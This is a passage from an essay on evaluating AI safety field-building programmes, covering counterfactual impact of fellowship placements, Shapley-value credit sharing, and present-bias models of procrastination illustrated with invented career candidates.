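MATS therefore does more harm than good through these jobs only if one capabilities hire does more harm than eight safety hires do good. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left. The person who gave the 8:1 figure now thinks the number is closer to 100, but considers ten plausible.

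The organisation that made these estimates looks better if they are high, and someone who trains Anthropic's models isn't a typical capabilities researcher. But by the 2023 estimate, that person would have to do as much harm as 40 to 80 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out the benefit of eight safety hires. A few exceptional people may do that much harm, but it is hard to believe that the average person training Anthropic's models does.

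It is easier to doubt that all eight safety hires do good. *What just happened?* argues that at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the idea of "alignment research" became twisted towards boosting capabilities. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay worried that methods for keeping today's models reliable might speed up progress but not work on much more capable models. If three of the eight safety hires actually did capabilities work, the balance would be 5 × *b* − 4 × *h*, which is negative if a capabilities hire does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a safety hire does good.

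To settle this, somebody would have to look at what each person does. Job titles aren't enough, and neither are employers' names, since MATS's 2025 alumni survey lists many people under both AI safety organisations and leading AI companies.

The 8:1 ratio also describes where alumni ended up, which is different from what MATS changed. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. This is a reasonable way to discount the harm, but many of the fellows in safety jobs might have ended up there anyway too. Here are two invented possibilities for 100 fellows, ten of whom work elsewhere in every case:

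| | In safety | In capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| With the fellowship | 80 | 10 |
| Without it, if many would have gone into industry | 50 | 40 |
| Without it, if nearly all were already heading for safety | 84 | 6 |

In the first case, the fellowship moves 30 people from capabilities into safety. In the second, it moves four people the other way, perhaps because AI companies noticed them at the fellowship. The alumni ratio is 8:1 in both cases. A near-miss study could distinguish them with almost no extra work if it recorded capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs.

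### A paper its author came to regret

Building a career can also do harm directly. Before 2019, someone at 80,000 Hours gave advice in a one-to-one call that was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The recipient published research to advance their career and later regretted publishing it, because they think it may help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

By most measures of career capital, the paper would count as progress. It may never hurt anyone, just as much of the safety research that 80,000 Hours helps people do may never protect anyone. The causal chain from the call to the paper to somebody else's dangerous technology is about as long as the chains behind the successes the organisation claims. 80,000 Hours counted the harm by listing the case among its mistakes, but didn't estimate how large the harm was.

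One case among so many calls doesn't suggest that such harm is common. But we know about this adviser's mistake partly because the author came to see the danger, and someone who never saw it wouldn't have reported it. Hanna should keep this in mind when she checks published tests of whether AI could help an amateur make a virus. If she published the questions that drew the most useful answers, she might help a reader who wants to make one. She could ask the two testers to review her analysis before she publishes it.

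80,000 Hours also presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prosecutors charged him, 80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted featuring him and changed how it vets such stories. Any organisation that would have taken some credit for his donations should accept a similar share of the blame for his customers' losses. Bergal counts his actions among the movement's substantial harms, but her best guess is that the movement's total effect is still very positive.

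### The careers people leave

One reader asked Bergal whether she had allowed for the good that people would do outside AI safety. The reader couldn't see why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people, or a background in public health, should switch, and had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to switch. Others replied that the field needs managers and recruiters as well as researchers, and that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk.

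Those two doctors may have been right to move, but a programme still has to subtract the value of what they would otherwise have done. In 2019, 80,000 Hours found that its estimates of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up, had been confused, which probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was.

Suppose a public health doctor saves five more lives a year than her replacement would, or 100 lives over 20 years. If she instead spent those years on AI safety and cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, she would save 80 of today's 8 billion people on average, so she should stay in public health. She should move if she could cut it by one in 10 million, which would save 800. People who also care about future generations would put both the 80 and the 800 much higher. Nobody can measure which reduction is closer to the one she would achieve, for the same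 reasons that nobody can observe the risk falling.

She has to allow for replacements in both jobs. The figure of five lives a year already excludes those the next doctor would have saved. If the AI safety employer's second choice would do 90% as much as she would, only 80 of the 800 lives depend on her, and she should stay in medicine after all.

### When several programmes claim the same person

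Programmes can also overstate their combined effect even when each counts correctly, as the five organisations did when each took full credit for recruiting Alice. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compares this with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where groups estimated deaths from different diseases by different methods and counted some deaths two or three times.

Marius Hobbhahn's account of founding Apollo Research shows how easily this happens with careers. He credits personal grants that removed his worries about money, his time at MATS, the mentor and others who encouraged him, and the funders who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of them, it would be true of each one that Apollo wouldn't exist without it. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes the same puzzle with a donor who gives $1 million because one organisation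 persuaded her to give and another helped her find the charities. The donor and both organisations were necessary for the donation.

Suppose three programmes helped one person into AI safety. If he needed all three, removing any one would have kept him out of the field, so each has a counterfactual impact of one person and the total is three. If any one alone would have been enough, removing one would have made no difference, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and the total is zero, even though the field gained one person.

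Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing credit by a method from game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices interact. Imagine the programmes arriving one at a time, and record how much each adds when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. In symbols, programme *i*'s share is

Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of programmes, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v* is what a group would achieve. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.

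Three programmes can arrive in six orders. If he needed all three, the last to arrive adds the whole person, and each programme is last in two of the six orders. If any one was enough, the first to arrive adds the whole person, and each is first in two of the six. So each gets a third in both cases. The shares can also be unequal, as when he needed the first programme and either of the others:

| What the person needed | Counterfactual claims | Total claimed | Shapley shares |
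|---|---|---|---|
| All three programmes | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of them | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The first, and either of the others | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Shapley values can divide harm in the same way. In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each make a copy of an AI model freely available, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. Each person's Shapley share is a million units. A programme is choosing whichever method favours it if it excuses its capabilities hires because they would have joined an AI company anyway, but claims a Shapley share of every safety researcher.

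Shapley shares are a poor guide to some decisions, however. Philosophy Now retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which you and three other rescuers can save 100 people, but only if all four of you take part. You could instead save 50 other people by yourself. Your equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so you might choose to save the 50 and leave the 100 to die. If the other three are already waiting for you, you should join them.

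Counterfactuals can mislead people who are all still choosing what to do. Sempere imagines 20 people who could each do 10 units of good alone, or join a project that achieves 100 units only if everyone takes part. Each might reason that joining adds 100 units and working alone adds 10. If they all join, they achieve 100 units instead of the 200 they could have achieved separately. They would make the better choice if they compared their Shapley shares, which are 5 units each for joining and 10 for working alone.

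Suppose one of Hanna's members attended her group, took a BlueDot Impact course and did a fellowship, and any one of the three would have been enough to lead him into AI safety. In a report on past work, she could fairly claim a third of his career. But if the other two programmes will continue whatever she does, the field would not lose people like him if she closed her group. If all three are thinking of closing, they need to talk to each other first. If the member who went to train a stronger model had come through the same three programmes, her report should also count a third of any harm he does.

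## Telling useful preparation from preparation that never ends

Hanna can divide the credit or blame for a member's work only if the member does some work. Some people who plan to work on AI safety never stop preparing, and for a year or two they look just like people who are about to start. Rosa, Dennis and Kofi, three invented people from Hanna's last course, have each studied machine learning for eighteen months. They go to the same events, say they want to test AI models, and have no job in the field.

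Rosa is still learning things the work requires. Dennis could do the work now, but nobody has hired him. Kofi could probably do some of it too, but he keeps putting off trying. Another course would help Rosa, waste Dennis's time and give Kofi a reason to wait until the autumn.

### What they did in the last six months

We can't separate them by their certificates, because all three finish their courses. It helps more to ask what each of them has tried, and who has seen the result:

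| | Rosa | Dennis | Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Two, both unsuccessful | 31, with four final interviews | None |
| Work shown to others | Three short analyses | Two finished projects, one of which a testing team used | None, though he has four drafts |
| Feedback | A tester found mistakes in her first analysis that she didn't repeat in her third | Two teams said he was their second choice | None, and he hasn't asked for any |
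| What they say they lack | Practice in testing large models, as in January | Nothing that an interviewer has named | Python in January, linear algebra in March, reinforcement learning in June |

Kofi's last entry is the most worrying, although people can have good reasons for naming a new gap. Someone may discover that she needs more statistics only after she learns to program. But she has closed the first gap by then, and often someone else has pointed out the second. Kofi chose all three gaps himself and never checked whether he had closed any of them. A tester could have told him in ten minutes whether linear algebra was holding him back.

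A few applications wouldn't prove much, because people can apply only where they are almost certain to be rejected. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. An average applicant to five of them would be rejected by all five about 86% of the time. Kofi could apply to those five, tell himself he had tried, and go back to his courses.

A lack of feedback is weaker evidence of endless preparation than a lack of applications. In one set of 25 interviews about careers and hiring in AI safety, seven people raised the lack of feedback. Many candidates hear little or nothing about why an employer rejected them, so Dennis may not know what went wrong, through no fault of his own. We should count how often each person asked for criticism as well as how often they got it.

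### Why someone can wait every month

Kofi may be sincere each time he says he will apply next month. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, explain such delays by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. If *u*₀ is how good or bad today is, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the periods after it, a person with present bias judges a plan by

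*u*₀ + *β* × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + …)

where *β* is less than 1. All later periods get the same weight, so in January Kofi would rather apply in May than in June. He changes his mind only when May arrives.

Suppose applying takes 10 units of effort and worry on the day, each month's delay does him 1 unit of harm, and his *β* is 0.8, so future burdens feel 80% as large to him as present ones. Applying today feels like 10. Applying next month feels like 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, so he waits. A month later he faces the same choice and waits again. After two years, the delay has done him 24 units of harm to avoid 10, and he still hasn't applied.

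He would never have agreed to a two-year delay, which would have felt like a loss of 27.2 at the start. Instead, he decided 24 times to wait one month, at a loss of only 1 each time. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) describes how small repeated errors of this kind can add up to a large loss.

The bias needn't be strong. With these costs, Kofi would keep waiting at any *β* below about 0.91. He would apply at once if a month's delay cost him more than 2.5, or if applying cost him less than 4.

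He wrongly expects to be more patient next month. If he knew he wouldn't be, he would apply within three months, because he can tolerate a delay of two months, which feels like 9.6, but not one of three months, which feels like 10.4. Once he realised that not applying today meant a delay of three months, he would apply today.

Having more chances to act can lengthen a delay. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order, and he gives future losses half their full weight. On each of the first three Saturdays he prefers to miss the next week's film instead, so he puts off the report until the last Saturday and misses the best film.

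Now suppose he has to choose between the first and third Saturdays. Missing a film worth 8 in two weeks feels like losing only 4, but that is still worse than missing one worth 3 today, so he writes the report on the first Saturday. If he can also use the second Saturday, he puts the report off twice and misses the film worth 8. David Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, shows that an extra opportunity can cause this kind of delay even if the person never uses it. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, which helps Rosa but makes each deadline easier for Kofi to skip.

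### The paper that replaces the email

Kofi's plans also tend to grow. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider people who choose which task to do as well as when to do it, and find that adding a more ambitious option can lead someone to do nothing. People pick the task with the best long-run result, but whether they start it today depends mostly on how the effort required today compares with what they would lose by a short delay.

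Suppose Kofi could email a short analysis to a tester. This would take 2 units of effort and bring 1 unit of benefit a month. He would send it today, because waiting a month would feel like 0.8 × (2 + 1) = 2.4, which is more than 2. Then he thinks of writing a full research paper, which would take 10 units of effort and bring 1.5 units of benefit a month. Over three years, the benefit minus the effort is 44 for the paper and 34 for the email, so he drops the email and plans the paper. But putting the paper off for a month feels like 0.8 × (10 + 1.5) = 9.2, which is less than 10, so he does neither.

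O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone with $10,000 to save for 30 years. She could easily move it from an account that pays 1% to one that pays 6%, but she decides to look for one that pays 6.2% and never gets round to it. She ends up with about $13,500. The easy move would have given her about $57,400, and the ideal account only $3,300 more. They also show that people may procrastinate more on important goals than on unimportant ones, because important goals lead to ambitious plans. People trying to prevent human extinction therefore have reason to worry about procrastinating.

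The model may not describe Kofi, though. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested the model's prediction that people who know about their present bias procrastinate less than people who don't. Participants had to do a task on one of three dates, and those who knew about their bias did it significantly later than those who didn't. So telling Kofi about present bias may not stop him from procrastinating.

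*Procrastination and Impatience* notes that many psychologists instead attribute procrastination to anxiety and low self-esteem. If Kofi is afraid of finding out that he isn't good enough, a kind first reader might help him more than a stern deadline. O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model, since real people run into deadlines or notice the pattern. They suspect that people are slow to recognise the pattern and don't apply the lesson to their next task.

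Waiting may also be the best strategy when how hard a task is changes over time, as the economist Kyle Hyndman points out. Rosa's applications should be easier to write and more likely to succeed once she has tested a large model, so she is right to hold off for a few months. Kofi could give the same reason for waiting, but after eighteen months he has no evidence that applying has become any easier.

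### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have measured how many people who prepare for AI safety work put off doing it indefinitely. One AI safety researcher argued that most effective altruists should spend their first working years building career capital, but conceded that many people keep building it and never use it for their real goals. His concession is more credible because he was arguing for career capital, but he gave no figures.

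Part of the problem is that programmes can count applications, graduates and placements more easily than they can track what happens afterwards. This is the main complaint in *what happens after we bring people into ai safety* (2026), which also cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, where 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents volunteered, so the true rates could be lower. They had also already found work, so we can't use their answers to estimate how many people are like Kofi.

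There are several small counts of people who left effective altruism or became less committed to it. For *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), the author listed 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, sorted them by how much of their income or effort they gave, and recorded where they stood about five years later. Hurford, in *EA Survey 2018*, compared the roughly 1,500 people who took the movement's survey in 2014 with the 885 respondents in 2018 who said they had joined by 2014. A later review added the people who had attended a retreat in 2014:

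| Group | Years | Left or became less involved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people giving about half their income, or equivalent effort | 5 | 44% |
| 22 people giving about a tenth | 5 | 64% |
| Respondents to the 2014 survey | 4 | About 40% |
| 69 people at the retreat | 6 | 14% (left) |
| The 24 speakers at the retreat | 6 | 4% (left) |

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Most people who stopped giving half their income went down to a tenth, and only about two of the 16 left altogether. Hurford didn't follow individuals, and some people who stayed in the movement may not have filled in the later survey.

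The choice of figure matters a lot to someone planning to prepare for eight years. If the rates stayed constant, 19% of those at the retreat would have left after eight years, while 72% of the 38 acquaintances would have left or become less committed. *Empirical data on value drift* concludes that people should be wary of very long preparation, especially if it leads to attractive jobs that do no particular good.

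But all of these counts would include Kofi among the people who stayed, because he goes to events, answers surveys and tells everyone he wants to work on AI safety. Hurford's comparison would count a woman as having left if she stopped answering surveys because she was busy testing models.

We know slightly more about people in Dennis's position, mostly from what they have written or told interviewers. One employer received 670 applications for a single post. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

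*I got into AI at the worst time possible* is by someone who decided in 2015 to work on AI, but thought they first needed to establish themselves and earn enough money. They studied computer science, worked in cybersecurity, and left in autumn 2022 with a grant for a year of study. ChatGPT came out two months later. Employers who rejected them usually reported 400 to 700 applicants per job. The writer sometimes reached the final interview at large AI companies, and couldn't tell whether it was wise to persist. Their situation seems to have been rather like Kofi's for several years, and then like Dennis's.

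The writer puts the chance of getting such a job at 0.25% at best. That would be right if employers chose applicants at random, and 100 applications would then give a 22% chance of at least one offer. But a candidate who reaches a final round of four has about a one in four chance, and one who never passes the first screening may have almost none.

### What each of them should do

Rosa should set a date to stop studying and decide now what she will do the day after. For example, she could arrange with the tester who reads her analyses to try testing a large model on 1 October. If she has four useful years left, another month of study is worthwhile only if it raises her later output by at least about 2%, which it probably does at her present rate of improvement. She should set only one date, because a second would make it easier to miss the first.

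Kofi should do a small piece of direct work before he takes another course. He could fix one bug in the free software that testing teams use. That might take a weekend, and the people who maintain the software would either accept the change or explain what was wrong with it.

He could also break the application into four steps, each taking 2.5 units of effort, and do one a month. If he skipped a step, he would delay the result by a month and lose 1 unit, so waiting would feel like 0.8 × (2.5 + 1) = 2.8. That is more than 2.5, so he does each step on time. He applies in the fourth month, having lost 3 units through delay instead of 24. Alternatively, he could promise a friend a forfeit for each month he fails to apply. The forfeit would only have to be worth 1.5 units to him, since 0.8 × (11 + 1.5) = 10.

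Dennis should first look at where his applications fail. If most employers reject him at the first screening, they may not be able to tell from his CV what he can do. He could publish his projects or ask the team that used one of them to vouch for him. If he keeps reaching final rounds and has a one-in-four chance of an offer each time, he would be rejected four times in a row 32% of the time, so a few more months of applying would be reasonable. He would be rejected ten times in a row only 6% of the time, so by then he should suspect that interviewers see a problem they aren't telling him about.

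At some point he should change the role he is applying for. People who replied to the cybersecurity worker suggested protecting AI companies' models from theft, which would use the worker's existing skills, or moving into governance. One suggested working an ordinary job three or four days a week and doing safety work on the other days. Another recommended a job in AI capabilities, but someone objected that people underestimate how much their colleagues change their beliefs.

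Dennis could also leave the field and give money. If employers' other candidates are nearly as good as he is, AI safety loses little when he leaves. Giving a tenth of a £60,000 salary would provide £6,000 a year, starting at once. His commitment might fade, so *Empirical data on value drift* suggests asking an employer to send the donations before the money reaches his bank account. It also recommends donor-advised funds, because he couldn't take money back out of them for himself.

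### Slow learners and hasty work

Hard deadlines can drive out people who develop slowly, and the senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues suggest that nobody can reliably identify these people in advance. Whether to give people longer depends on how much time is left and what else they could do. Suppose 70 people miss a twelve-month deadline. After another year of study, 20 of them would be ready and the other 50 would return to other work, a year late. If three useful years remain, giving all 70 the extra year is worthwhile only if a year of their other work is worth less than 36% of a year of direct work. If 19 years remain, that threshold rises to 84%.

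A programme can do better by extending the deadline only for people who are improving. Suppose it picks 25 of the 70, including 15 of the 20 who would succeed. With three years left, the extra year is worthwhile if their other work is worth less than 55% of direct work. This is a good reason to review progress halfway through, which would give Rosa more time but not Kofi.

Pressure to be useful immediately can also produce poor work. The researcher who wrote about unused career capital guessed that new graduates spend six months to two years in their first job before they are a net benefit to their employer. He also worried that inexperienced people would embarrass their organisations in public. If 2,000 newcomers each sent out a hasty analysis that took a senior researcher two hours to read, senior researchers would spend 4,000 hours reading them, or more than two years of full-time work,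 in a field already short of mentors.

The pressure can be bad for newcomers too. *what happens after we bring people into ai safety* describes someone who arrived at a residency fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career.

Kofi's first piece of work should be easy for other people to check and undo. The software fix qualifies because the maintainers can test it quickly and remove it if it causes trouble. A public post about the weaknesses of a virus test is not easy to check or undo.

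### Hanna's reviews in June and December

Suppose that in January 2027 Hanna starts the plan she emailed to her cousin, and they agree to review it after six months as well as after twelve.

| | End of June | End of December |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | None | 14, with two interviews and one final round |
| Work shown to others | One analysis of a published test, sent to two testers | The corrected analysis, sent to a workshop, and a 12-hour paid trial |
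| Feedback | One tester found a serious error | The workshop turned the analysis down as too narrow. Two teams praised her statistics but wanted someone who had designed a test without supervision |
| What she says she lacks | Practice, and "a proper paper" | Experience of designing a test alone |

In June she partly resembles Rosa. She has repeated a published test without help, and she has learned from criticism. The tester pointed out that many of the questions in her analysis were variants of one another, so the test provided less information and had a wider margin of error than she had assumed. She corrected the analysis within a week.

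But she hasn't applied for anything. In March she meant to check one test, and by June she wants to review twelve before she applies anywhere. When her cousin asks why, she says the full review would make her a much stronger candidate. He replies that the same reason would justify doing a doctorate first.

They agree that she will stop studying on 31 July, drop the other eleven tests, submit her existing analysis by the end of August and apply for at least ten jobs by the end of October. For each deadline she misses, she will spend a Saturday clearing his garage.

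She meets all three dates, but in December she misses the target she set at the start, which was 40 hours of paid work or an accepted analysis. She points out that the trial was paid and that the team seemed pleased with it. Her cousin reads her the target and says that 12 hours falls short of it. Her belief in the plan falls to 25%, as she had agreed, or to perhaps 35% if she also counts having repeated the published test.

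Hanna is no longer putting off the attempt, and another course wouldn't give her what the two teams asked for. She could spend 2028 designing a test on her own, but she has no offer of supervision and no team is waiting to use the result. If she had four useful years when she started, she now has three. Another year of preparation would leave two, so it would have to make her one and a half times as productive for her to get as much done.

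She decides to stop preparing. In January she applies for five statistics jobs, as she had promised, two of them at accounting firms that plan to audit AI developers under the Illinois law. One of the firms offers her a job checking whether developers ran the tests they had promised, and she accepts. If Congress blocks the audits, she will have an ordinary statistics job and give away a tenth of her salary. She will return to testing models only if the team that gave her the trial pays her for another 40 hours of work by the end of September 2028. She emails that date to her cousin too.
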